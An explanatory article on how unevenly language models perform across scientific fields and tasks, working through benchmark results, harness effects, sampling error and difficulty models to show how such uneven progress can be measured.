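# Uneven ability of language models across the sciences, and how to measure progress that is not uniform

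## What uneven ability means and how it shows in test scores

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write code and work through problems. Scientists use them to review literature and design experiments, but their ability at this work is uneven. A model may solve a hard problem in one branch of chemistry and fail at a routine one in a neighbouring branch, and the best model for one task is often not the best for another. Researchers call this jaggedness. It makes it harder to estimate how much research the models can do, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at a similar one.

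A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, and the company's GPT-6 Astra is one in autumn 2026. Frontier models today are mostly *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they give an answer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, explained that when developers train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, the models learn on their own to break problems into smaller calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reasoning can make a large difference. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for as many distinct and coherent ideas as they could produce in answer to open scientific questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, averaged about 18 ideas per question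 without the extra reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it.

An *AI scientist* is a system meant to carry out several stages of research, from hypothesis to written result, with little human direction. The term describes only what the system is meant to do, so evidence of how well it works has to come from tests such as the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE) of December 2025, which gives models both single research questions and whole projects.

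### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

By 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed that computers' abilities were uneven. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that the brain's machinery for sensing and moving has been evolving for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand, so abstract thought seems hard only because people are new at it. His observation about computers became a rule of thumb, known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers and vice versa.

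The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has tested the rule. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and the tasks AI researchers discuss are not a fair sample. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out both kinds of task creates a negative relation between human and machine difficulty among the rest, purely through selection. He adds that computer vision, once a stock example of the paradox, became tractable around 2012 with the arrival of deep learning. This is a good objection to using human difficulty to predict what machines will do next, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that human difficulty is a poor guide in either direction.

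The word "jagged" entered the discussion with that weaker claim. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026; working paper September 2023) report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4 while others had no AI. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution. They could not have predicted this from how difficult the tasks looked. The researchers called the boundary a "jagged technological frontier", where "frontier" means the limit of what AI does well, not the newest models. Because they chose the failing task deliberately, the experiment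 shows that such tasks exist in ordinary professional work but not how common they are. It also measured people working with a 2023 model, rather than the model alone.

Karpathy used nearly the same phrase, "jagged intelligence", in a social media post on 25 July 2024. He wrote that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get wrong which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper on the consulting experiment, replied within three minutes and pointed him to that paper. Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Such examples go out of date quickly, but new ones keep appearing. The Indian Express reported one from a few months after AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When an engineer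 told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

### People as the yardstick

The advice to walk looks absurd beside Olympiad mathematics because no person who could do the mathematics would give that advice. Karpathy wrote that models succeed or fail "by human standards", whereas in people many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in models. An exam that works well for people can therefore mislead when a model takes it. It can also mislead because its designers could assume that no candidate had memorised a large part of the internet.

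Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are uneven too, they point out, so they take a whole population as the baseline and ask how far a model's pattern departs from it. On their definition a model with the same peaks and troughs as people would count as smooth, and so would one that fell short of people by the same margin at everything. (They also propose a jaggedness index, which condenses the spread of a model's results relative to people into one number.)

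How a model's ability is judged depends on which people it is compared with. A model that can name the product of an organic reaction is far ahead of most adults but might be behind working chemists. For scientific work, the comparison with experts is usually the one that matters. But few chemists are also experts in neuroscience, so a model that trails the specialists in every field may still have a broader range of ability than any one researcher.

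### Benchmarks, saturation and harnesses

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the share of tasks solved. GSM8K, for instance, has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, while FrontierMath ranges from undergraduate to research mathematics. A benchmark has reached *saturation* when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and describes this as the ceiling. A successor can gain at most two percentage points on that tier, however much better it is at mathematics.

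Every score also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model during the test, which determines what tools it has, what it can remember and whether it may retry. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions that untrained people can solve, is an extreme case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, enough to saturate the benchmark, in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long sessions.

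TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the richer harness even with its reasoning set to none. News coverage, including TNW's own, had placed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard harness. Smaller differences in test setup also affect scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the test configuration. A gap of a few points between scores from different testers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

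### Field effect, model effect and interaction

Suppose two models take benchmarks in three sciences, in the same harness and under the same conditions. The scores in the table are imaginary.

| Case | Model | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Parallel | B | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Crossing | A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Crossing | B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

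In the parallel case, both models score 40 points higher in chemistry than in physics. This is a *field effect*, a difference between fields that the models share. Model A also beats model B by ten points in every field, which is a *model effect*, so a laboratory would choose A whatever its science. These two effects and the overall average determine every score. The average of all six scores is 55, chemistry is 20 points above it and physics 20 below, and A is 5 above and B 5 below. A's chemistry score, for example, is 55 + 20 + 5 = 80.

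In the crossing case, A keeps its scores and B's are in the reverse order. Both models and all three fields now average 60, so a table of averages would show two tied models and three equally hard sciences. The differences in scores come entirely from the *interaction*, the part of a score specific to a pairing of model and field. A is the better choice for a chemist and B for a physicist. Model A is exactly as uneven here as in the parallel case, so knowing that a model is jagged does not show whether the best model depends on the field.

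Actual results mix the patterns. *L2-Bench* (2026), for example, tested nine models on 1,000 tasks in the design of language teaching, a field outside science. Larger models ranked higher, and the same tasks tended to be easy or hard across models, yet no frontier model led on both structured and open-ended tasks. Mathur and colleagues compared general and scientific creativity scores for 30 model variants, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The scores correlated at 0.76, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. But the rankings differed, with Anthropic's models doing relatively better on the scientific questions and OpenAI's on the general ones.

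Each cell of such a table is itself an average and can hide a lot of variation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if nobody can tell where the holes are. In Mathur and colleagues' data, the strongest models also varied most from question to question, producing many ideas on some and hardly any on others.

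### Why 80% in one field and 40% in another may reflect equal ability

Model A's scores of 80 in chemistry and 40 in physics don't prove that it is better at chemistry, because the chemistry questions may be easier. Mathur and colleagues found that models produced fewer than half as many ideas on scientific questions as on general ones, and they acknowledge that either scientific creativity is harder or their benchmark is. "Fraction completed" scores can loosely rank models, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues, but they have no fixed unit for measuring progress.

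Guessing also makes uneven scores harder to interpret. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) compared three models across areas of linguistics and found that accuracy was highest on vocabulary and verb categories and among the lowest on sound systems. In every area, however, the models scored lower than they would have by always giving that area's most common answer. After correcting for this, the order of the areas stayed largely the same, but the models no longer appeared competent even in their best areas.

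A cleaner way to think about difficulty comes from the design of exams for people. Give each model an ability and each question a difficulty, on one scale, and suppose that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Plotted against ability, this *logistic curve* is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Its success rate is 73% if its ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three, so each further unit adds less. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the rates at one, two and three units below the difficulty are 27%, 12% and 5%.

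The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between a model's ability and the questions' difficulty from its score. If, for simplicity, all the questions in a field are equally hard, a score of 80% means the model's ability is 1.39 units above the difficulty, and 40% means it is 0.41 units below. Suppose model A has an ability of exactly 1 in both sciences. It would score 80% in chemistry and 40% in physics if the chemistry questions had a difficulty of −0.39 and the physics questions 1.41. A model would get the same scores if the questions in both fields were equally hard and it were 1.8 units better at chemistry. Testing more models does not show which explanation is right, because adding the same amount to the difficulty of every physics question and to every model's ability at physics leaves all the predicted scores unchanged.

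Comparisons within a field avoid this problem. When two models answer the same physics questions, the difficulty cancels, leaving only the difference between the models. In the crossing case, A is 1.8 units ahead of B in chemistry and 1.8 units behind in physics, and adjusting for question difficulty cannot remove that reversal. A reversal is therefore better evidence about the models than a field effect is, provided that the scores are precise enough and the questions were not in either model's training data.

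A lead that only grows or shrinks from field to field is weaker evidence of uneven ability, because its size also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose one model is always one unit ahead of another in ability. On questions whose difficulty lies halfway between them, their scores differ by about 24 points. The gap is 15 points on easier questions, where the better model scores 88%, and 7 points on questions so hard that it scores only 12%.

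Comparing ability between fields requires a common reference, usually people. Suppose chemists score 90% on the chemistry questions and physicists score 45% on the physics questions. Model A, which scores 80% and 40%, is 0.8 log-odds units below the chemists but only 0.2 below the physicists, so it is closer to the experts in physics, even though its raw score there is lower. This comparison works only if the chemists are as good at chemistry as the physicists are at physics, and if people and models take the tests under similar conditions. These conditions often differ. People may get instructions and practice trials that the model does not, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and a model may have the ability being tested but be unable to answer in the required format.

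## How much scores differ between fields, tasks and models

The most detailed comparison of models across the sciences is the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), from Song, Lu and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025). They built it with panels of specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The panels began with research projects they cared about, such as finding new ways to make the malaria drug artemisinin, and split them into *scenarios*, tasks that can also be part of other projects. The artemisinin project, for example, involves predicting the products of reactions and working out molecules' structures from laboratory measurements. The SDE has 1,125 questions across 43 scenarios. The specialists wrote some questions by hand, especially those about experiments, and used templates to generate others from open datasets. They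 kept a question only if the panel agreed that it was valid and its answer correct.

Song and colleagues tested ten models on the questions, the newest released in autumn 2025. The table shows the best score in each field and the score of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Field | Questions | Best score | Model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.69 |
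| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 |
| Materials | 486 | 0.75 | GPT-5 | 0.75 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 | GPT-5 | 0.60 |

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on the GPQA-Diamond quiz, higher than any model's score in any SDE field. SDE's questions are different and may simply be harder, though The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* bases its headline on this contrast. One SDE scenario asks how many electrons a metal atom in a compound has lost and how the remaining ones pair up, given only the compound's structure. Song and colleagues consider this practically impossible for experts without software, so a model with a low score there isn't necessarily worse than chemists at this task.

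*SciEvalKit* (2025), a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that combines more than 15 science benchmarks, shows a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored nearly 90 on general tasks and below 60 on scientific ones. Here too, the gap could exist because the scientific questions were harder.

### Retrosynthesis and NMR

Scores differ much less between fields than between tasks within a field. GPT-5's field scores range from 0.60 to 0.75, but within chemistry it scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis and 0.23 on finding structures from NMR spectra.

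*Retrosynthesis* means planning how to make a molecule by working backwards. A chemist looks for a bond in the target that a known reaction could form, imagines breaking it, and does the same with the pieces until they are chemicals a laboratory can buy. SDE's questions cover a single step. Each question gives the model a target molecule and several ways to break it up, and the model has to pick the one that fits a known type of reaction. The wrong options come from unrelated reactions.

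*Nuclear magnetic resonance* (NMR) spectroscopy measures the radio frequencies at which atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field. The frequency depends on a nucleus's surroundings, so a hydrogen atom near an oxygen atom gives a peak in a different place from one in the middle of a carbon chain. The area of a hydrogen peak shows how many atoms share that position, and the number of smaller peaks it splits into shows how many neighbours they have. The chemist has to find a molecule that would produce all the peaks. SDE gives the model the molecular formula and the spectral data, and the model must write out the complete structure.

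GPT-5 chose its retrosynthesis answers from a list but had to construct its answers in the other task. Lucky guesses explain little of the gap in scores. If each retrosynthesis question had four options, a model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 0.85. But recognising a sensible step is easier than producing one, and in SDE's project tests, models that had done well on these questions struggled to write valid multi-step routes.

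The two scores also measure different things. The retrosynthesis score is the share of questions answered correctly. For NMR, Song and colleagues used *Tanimoto similarity*, which gives partial credit for a molecule that resembles the right one. A program lists the small structural fragments in the proposed molecule and in the correct one, then divides the number of fragments found in both lists by the number of different fragments in the two lists combined. If the lists contain 20 and 25 fragments and have 9 in common, the score is 9/36, or 0.25. GPT-5's average of 0.23 could mean it found 7 of the 31 structures exactly and scored nothing on the rest, or it found none but proposed a slightly similar molecule each time. The share it solved can't be above 0.23 and is probably lower, because even unrelated molecules usually have some fragments in common.

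### How large a gap has to be

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model would succeed on a share *p* of all possible questions of some kind, its score on *n* of them, chosen at random, has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About two times in three, the score will fall within one standard error of the true value. GPT-5's score of 0.23 on 31 NMR questions has a standard error of about 0.08, and its score of 0.85 on 48 retrosynthesis questions has a standard error of about 0.05. The NMR task gives partial credit, and in that case the formula gives the largest possible standard error, so the actual one may be smaller than 0.08. The difference between the two scores is 0.62, which is nearly seven times its standard error of 0.09. That is far too large to be due to chance, even though choosing two extreme scenarios from a long list tends to exaggerate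 the gap.

Smaller gaps are much less reliable. Each of the ten biology scenarios has 20 questions, so a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10. If one model scores 0.10 higher than another on the same 20 questions, they might disagree on six, with the higher-scoring model right on four and the other right on two. Even if each model were equally likely to be the one that was right on each of those six questions, a split at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time.

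Large differences between models can show up even with 20 questions. In one biology scenario, models must judge whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a guideline for predicting whether the body can absorb a drug taken by mouth. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.65 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, scored 1.00. The two differed on seven questions, and R1 answered all seven correctly. If the models were equally good, all seven would favor the same model about once in 64 times.

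Song and colleagues use a looser standard when they compare GPT-5 with the older o3. They call a difference of more than 0.075 significant, and by that rule GPT-5 is significantly worse than o3 in eight scenarios. In a 20-question scenario, a difference of two questions is enough to pass the threshold. Some of the eight differences may be real, but we can't tell which ones from this rule.

The number of questions in each scenario also affects the field scores, because Song and colleagues average over scenarios, not questions. Chemistry has 12 scenarios. The one on infrared spectra has five questions and the one on molecular properties has 58, yet each contributes a twelfth of the chemistry score. An infrared question therefore counts nearly 12 times as much as a question about molecular properties. If a model got four infrared questions right instead of one, its chemistry score would rise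 by 0.05.

A field's average also depends on whether scenarios or questions count equally. The mean of GPT-5's retrosynthesis and NMR scores is 0.54 if scenarios count equally and 0.61 if questions do, because retrosynthesis, where GPT-5 scores higher, has more questions. In materials, one scenario on safety classification has 140 of the 486 questions. It would make up 29% of the field's score if questions counted equally, but it makes up less than a tenth because Song and colleagues average over scenarios. Their method treats each kind of task as equally important, but it lets a few questions in a small scenario have a large effect.

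If every chemistry question had a 60% chance of success, the chemistry score would have a standard error of about 0.04. Claude Opus 4.1 leads GPT-5 in biology by 0.02, or four questions in 200, which is well within an error of that size. The gap of 0.15 between GPT-5's scores in materials and chemistry is probably too large to be luck with the questions, but it depends on which scenarios the panels chose. Without NMR, GPT-5's chemistry score would be 0.63.

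### The hardest questions

Song and colleagues built a harder test, SDE-hard, from the two questions in each scenario that the leading models most often got wrong. Models scored below 0.12 on its 86 questions, or about ten correct answers at most. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer and costs 12 times as much, correctly answered nine questions that all the other models missed. It also failed to respond to eight questions before the time limit.

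Scores on a test like this are low partly because its makers chose questions that models had failed. This selection also favours any model that wasn't used to choose the questions. If four models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, all four will miss it one time in 16, and it may then enter the hard set as a question no model can answer. A fifth model of the same ability would still get it right half the time. GPT-5 Pro was not among the four models that Song and colleagues compared most closely, so some of its lead may come from this effect. Questions with a wrong answer key are also likely to end up in the hard set, because good models' correct answers will be marked wrong. The panels checked every answer, but later work on physics benchmarks shows that many errors can survive expert review.

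### Counting ideas

SDE's questions have definite answers, but Mathur and colleagues tested more open-ended work with SciAidanBench, a set of 155 questions by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One asks for a new method of delivering gene-editing machinery into specific cells. The model gives one idea at a time and can see its earlier ones. The run stops when an idea is too similar to a previous one or doesn't answer the question coherently, and the score is the number of ideas up to that point. Another model, o1-mini, judges coherence, and both o1-mini and a program that compares the meanings of texts judge novelty. An idea needs only 15 points out of 100 for coherence, so the score reflects quantity and variety much more than scientific merit.

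Scientific and general scores have a correlation of 0.76, so a straight-line relation with general scores accounts for about 58% (0.76 squared) of the variation in scientific scores. Part of the rest will be noise, but some may reflect real differences in what models are good at. The 30 model variants come from only 19 base models, some of which appear several times with different reasoning settings, so the sample is effectively smaller than 30.

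Mathur and colleagues treat the stronger models' wider variation between questions as a sign of unevenness, but the stopping rule alone could produce it. Suppose a model is equally good at every question and has the same chance of failing at every idea. If it averages *m* ideas, its counts will have a standard deviation of √(m(m + 1)), which grows with the average, from about 10.5 when *m* is 10 to 33.5 when *m* is 33.

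In practice, new ideas get harder to find as the list grows, which narrows the spread somewhat, but a stronger model would still tend to have a wider range. Averages and ranges alone can't distinguish this effect from uneven ability. Dividing each model's standard deviation by its average would help, but a better check would be to run every question several times and see whether the same questions keep producing long lists.

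The field profiles are also uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. But SciAidanBench has an average of only 17 questions in each of its nine subfields. If counts vary as much as the constant-failure calculation implies, a subfield average of 33 ideas has a standard error of about 8, so only large differences between a model's subfield averages would be evidence of specialisation.

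Combining models increased the number of ideas. One method, the router, sends each question to the model with the best score in that subfield, and it matched or beat the strongest single model in every subfield. This result was guaranteed, because Mathur and colleagues used the same scores to choose the model for each subfield and to judge the router. A fair test would choose the models on one set of questions and score the router on another.

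In the best combination, five models each proposed an idea at every step, and a sixth model call picked the most promising. This beat every model used alone overall, but it also generated five times as many proposals, and a single model given five attempts per step might also have improved. When the five models all came from different companies, which meant including weaker ones, the group did worse than the best single model.

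Mathur and colleagues published in May 2026, but the strongest models they tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025. Newer models may have quite different strengths and weaknesses.

### Physics scores of newer models

The models Song and colleagues tested on SDE also date from 2025 or earlier. Later benchmarks use different questions, so they can't directly show that a gap in SDE has closed, but they show which kinds of work have become easier for models.

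Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, tested models at OpenAI on 100 olympiad-style problems with short answers and 60 research problems, each meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems, after scoring 92% on GPQA. Models did best in chemistry on both sets, while physics came second on the olympiad problems and last on the research problems. With only 20 research problems per subject, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the order of subjects on that set is weak evidence of real differences between them.

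The 52-point gap between the two sets is much too large to be sampling error, but part of it comes from how Wang and colleagues wrote and graded the problems. An answer to a research problem counts as a success only if it earns at least seven points out of ten, so a model that always earned six would score zero. The writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's own models had handled well.

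Physics scores have since changed the most, and much of the change came from correcting the tests. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced a set of research-level physics problems and reported that GPT-5 showed early promise on narrow tasks but had minimal success with full problems. Nearly a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 32%. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues then asked physicists to examine CritPt and five other benchmarks. The physicists fixed or removed questions that were faulty or had faulty answer keys, and the researchers graded the models again. The table shows the percentage scores before and after these changes for four of the six benchmarks.

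| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench (up to olympiad level) | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

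Most of the apparent mistakes on PHYBench were grading errors. For example, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. Such errors can also create false differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, but correcting the errors brought them level.

The rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by specialists, should be interpreted more cautiously. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score equals about 96 correct answers out of 202, and its corrected score about 91 out of 116. The percentage rose because 86 questions were removed. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, so any faulty question on which its answer happened to match the answer key stayed in and counted in its favour.

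The physicists had no access to CritPt's official answers and worked out their own. Graded against those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on 56 problems, before any corrections to the problems' wording. If the physicists' answers are right, most of the difference between that score and the published 32% came from the grading.

This review did not cover SDE's physics questions, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's score of 0.60 reflects errors in the test. But low scores on well-defined physics problems are no longer good evidence that frontier models can't solve them. The models still differ on the hardest problems. The three are within three points of each other on the corrected PHYBench, where all score near the top of the scale, but up to 33 points apart on CritPt. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran CritPt at a high reasoning setting and the other two ran it at their maximum, which may explain some of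 the gap.

### Chemistry and biology scores of newer models

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 recent models on the theory papers of 13 science olympiads. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in all three subjects, with 95% in biology, 90% in physics and 86% in chemistry. Compared with the best human contestant, it scored 9% higher at the 2023 international biology olympiad, 1% higher at the 2025 international physics olympiad and 14% lower at the 2025 international chemistry olympiad. Nine of the 13 papers, including those three, were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so some of them may have been in its training data.

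The best model again depended on the test. GPT-5.5 came fifth over all 13 contests but first on the four from 2026, with 93% against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 88%. For those four, Zhao and colleagues gave the original images to models that could process them, whereas the other nine contests were text only, so the change in ranking may come from the test conditions.

Scores varied more within each science than between sciences. Averaged over the models, chemistry scores ranged from 87% on spectroscopy and other analytical questions to 35% on *stereochemistry*, which concerns how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. Models often named the right type of reaction but put a group of atoms in the wrong position. In biology, they scored 91% on biochemistry and 64% on interpreting experimental data. The exact figures are uncertain because some categories contain few questions and a language model sorted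 the questions into them. Still, the gap of about 50 points within chemistry is similar in size to the one in SDE.

Olympiad questions divide the work into steps and give credit for each, so the high spectroscopy score may not mean that models have overcome their weakness with NMR. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. They gave GPT-5.5 the molecular formula and raw instrument data, let it run Python programs, and counted a structure only if it was exactly right. GPT-5.5 found 62% of the structures in a large set of simple teaching molecules, 40% in a set of 15 small molecules and 13% in a set of 34 drug-like ones. Its average Tanimoto similarity on these sets, in the same order, was 0.73, 0.56 and 0.39. All three are above GPT-5's 0.23 in SDE, although the molecules, data and tools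 were different.

Specialised software helped. With tools for processing spectra and checking candidate molecules, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, found the structures of 81% of the teaching molecules, 71% of the set of 15 and 21% of the drug-like molecules. Graduate students had found 67% of the set of 15, less than one molecule behind the model. GPT-5.4 with the same tools did as well as Kimi K2.6 on the teaching molecules but found only 8% of the drug-like ones, a difference of about four molecules, which is too few to show which model is better at them. Models from 2026 can solve many simple NMR problems but still fail on most drug-like molecules.

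## How models do on whole research projects

Besides SDE's questions, Song and colleagues gave models eight whole projects, in which a model also has to decide what to try next. In each project, the model searches many possibilities, such as molecules, crystals or equations, for the best one. All eight projects use a version of the same loop.

In the protein project, the search starts with 200 versions of a protein, most of them random mutations of a natural one. A program picks two versions, favouring those with high scores, and the model proposes a new version by altering one or combining both. This repeats until there are 100 valid proposals, which a scoring program then rates. The best 200 of the old and new versions go into the next round, and the search ends after eight rounds.

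None of the projects involves new laboratory work. In the gene-editing project, the model picks, in each of five rounds, 128 genes to alter. A program then looks up what happened when scientists altered those genes in human immune cells.

Projects cost much more to run than questions, so Song and colleagues tested only four models on all eight projects: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning. The table compares the best of the four on six of the projects with conventional methods.

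| Project | Best model | Result | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning routes to make molecules | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% of targets | 26–83% |
| Designing molecules to act on the protein JNK3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.55–0.79 |
| Designing stable new crystals | GPT-5 | 55% of proposals | 3% |
| Improving protein sequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Finding equations that fit data | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% of systems | 14% |
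| Finding the lowest energy of 12 interacting spins | DeepSeek-R1 | −19.98 | −19.98 |

In the gene-editing project, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found 83 genes with the desired effect, DeepSeek-R1 found 74 and GPT-5-chat found 50. In the remaining project, on metal complexes, all three reasoning models found the best candidate.

No model led on all eight projects, and the leader changed even within the project on drug-like molecules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the four at designing molecules to act on JNK3 and on a second protein, but it came last when the goal was a set of properties based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin, scoring slightly below two conventional programs.

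Some of the leads are too small to mean much. The percentages for equations all correspond to whole numbers out of 29, so DeepSeek-R1 probably beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a single system. On proteins, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.871 and GPT-5-chat scored 0.858. The gap is much larger in the spin project, where GPT-5 reached only −13.16, but that project uses a single set of 12 spins. A computer can check all 4,096 of their arrangements.

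The protein project's comparison with a conventional method is a fair test of what a model adds, because the conventional method started from the same sequences and used the same loop, with random changes in place of the model's proposals. The crystal project's comparison is less fair, because the models' search began with known stable crystals and the program that guided the search also assessed the final stability. The gap between 55% and 3% therefore can't be credited to the models alone.

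### Multiplying the stages

Song and colleagues explain the changing leader by pointing out that each project combines several kinds of task, so weakness at any of them can hold a model back. In the simplest version of this theory, a project is a chain of stages and succeeds only if every stage does. If the stages are also independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of the chances for each stage:

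P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a project has three stages, and a model's chances of completing them are 90%, 80% and 20%. It will complete the whole project 14% of the time. Raising its chance at the first stage to 100% would increase this only to 16%, while doubling its chance at the last stage to 40% would increase it to 29%. A developer who wants the model to complete more projects should usually work on its weakest stage.

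Unevenness itself lowers the share of projects completed in this calculation. The uneven model's chances of success at the three stages average 0.63. A model with a 0.63 chance at every stage would complete 25% of projects, nearly twice as many as the uneven model.

The stages of a real project are rarely independent. If a project that is easy at one stage tends to be easy at the others, the uneven model's chance of success will be higher than 14%. It can't be higher than 20%, because a project that fails at the model's weakest stage fails altogether. It could be as low as zero if the model got the last stage right only on projects where it had already failed at an earlier one.

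### Metal complexes and synthesis routes

Two of SDE's projects turned out differently than expected from the question scores. In one, the model has to find the palladium complex with the highest *polarisability*, which is how easily an electric field shifts its electrons. The model gets 20 example complexes and a list of 50 ligands, the molecules or ions that attach to the metal. It proposes ten complexes per round, a simulation calculates their properties, and all the results go into the next prompt.

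GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each found the best of 1.37 million metal complexes within 100 proposals, whichever of the five sets of starting examples they were given. A search that picked 100 complexes at random would find it about once in 13,700 tries. But no model did well on SDE's questions about the properties of metal complexes, such as how readily they gain electrons.

A model can do well on the project without being able to answer those questions, because the simulation calculates the properties for it. The model can look at which ligands appear in the best complexes and combine them. Polarisability also tends to increase with a molecule's size, which probably makes the search easier than one would expect from the figure of 1.37 million. But the simulation's feedback isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5-chat had the same feedback and missed the best complex from all five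 starting sets.

In retrosynthesis, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on questions about single steps but found routes for only 53 of the 100 target molecules. Only 29% of the steps it proposed were valid, and it made an average of 47 attempts per target. It is therefore a coincidence that its success rate is close to the 52% expected for a four-step route if each step had an 85% chance of success (0.85⁴).

A valid step had to match a reaction in a database and use correctly written molecules. More than half of GPT-5's steps used reactions that weren't in the database, though some of those may have been sensible chemistry. GPT-5 also often wrote molecules incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, but in 19% of its steps it made mistakes updating the list of molecules in the route. SDE's retrosynthesis questions don't test this kind of bookkeeping, so a calculation based on question scores would leave out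 a stage where models often fail.

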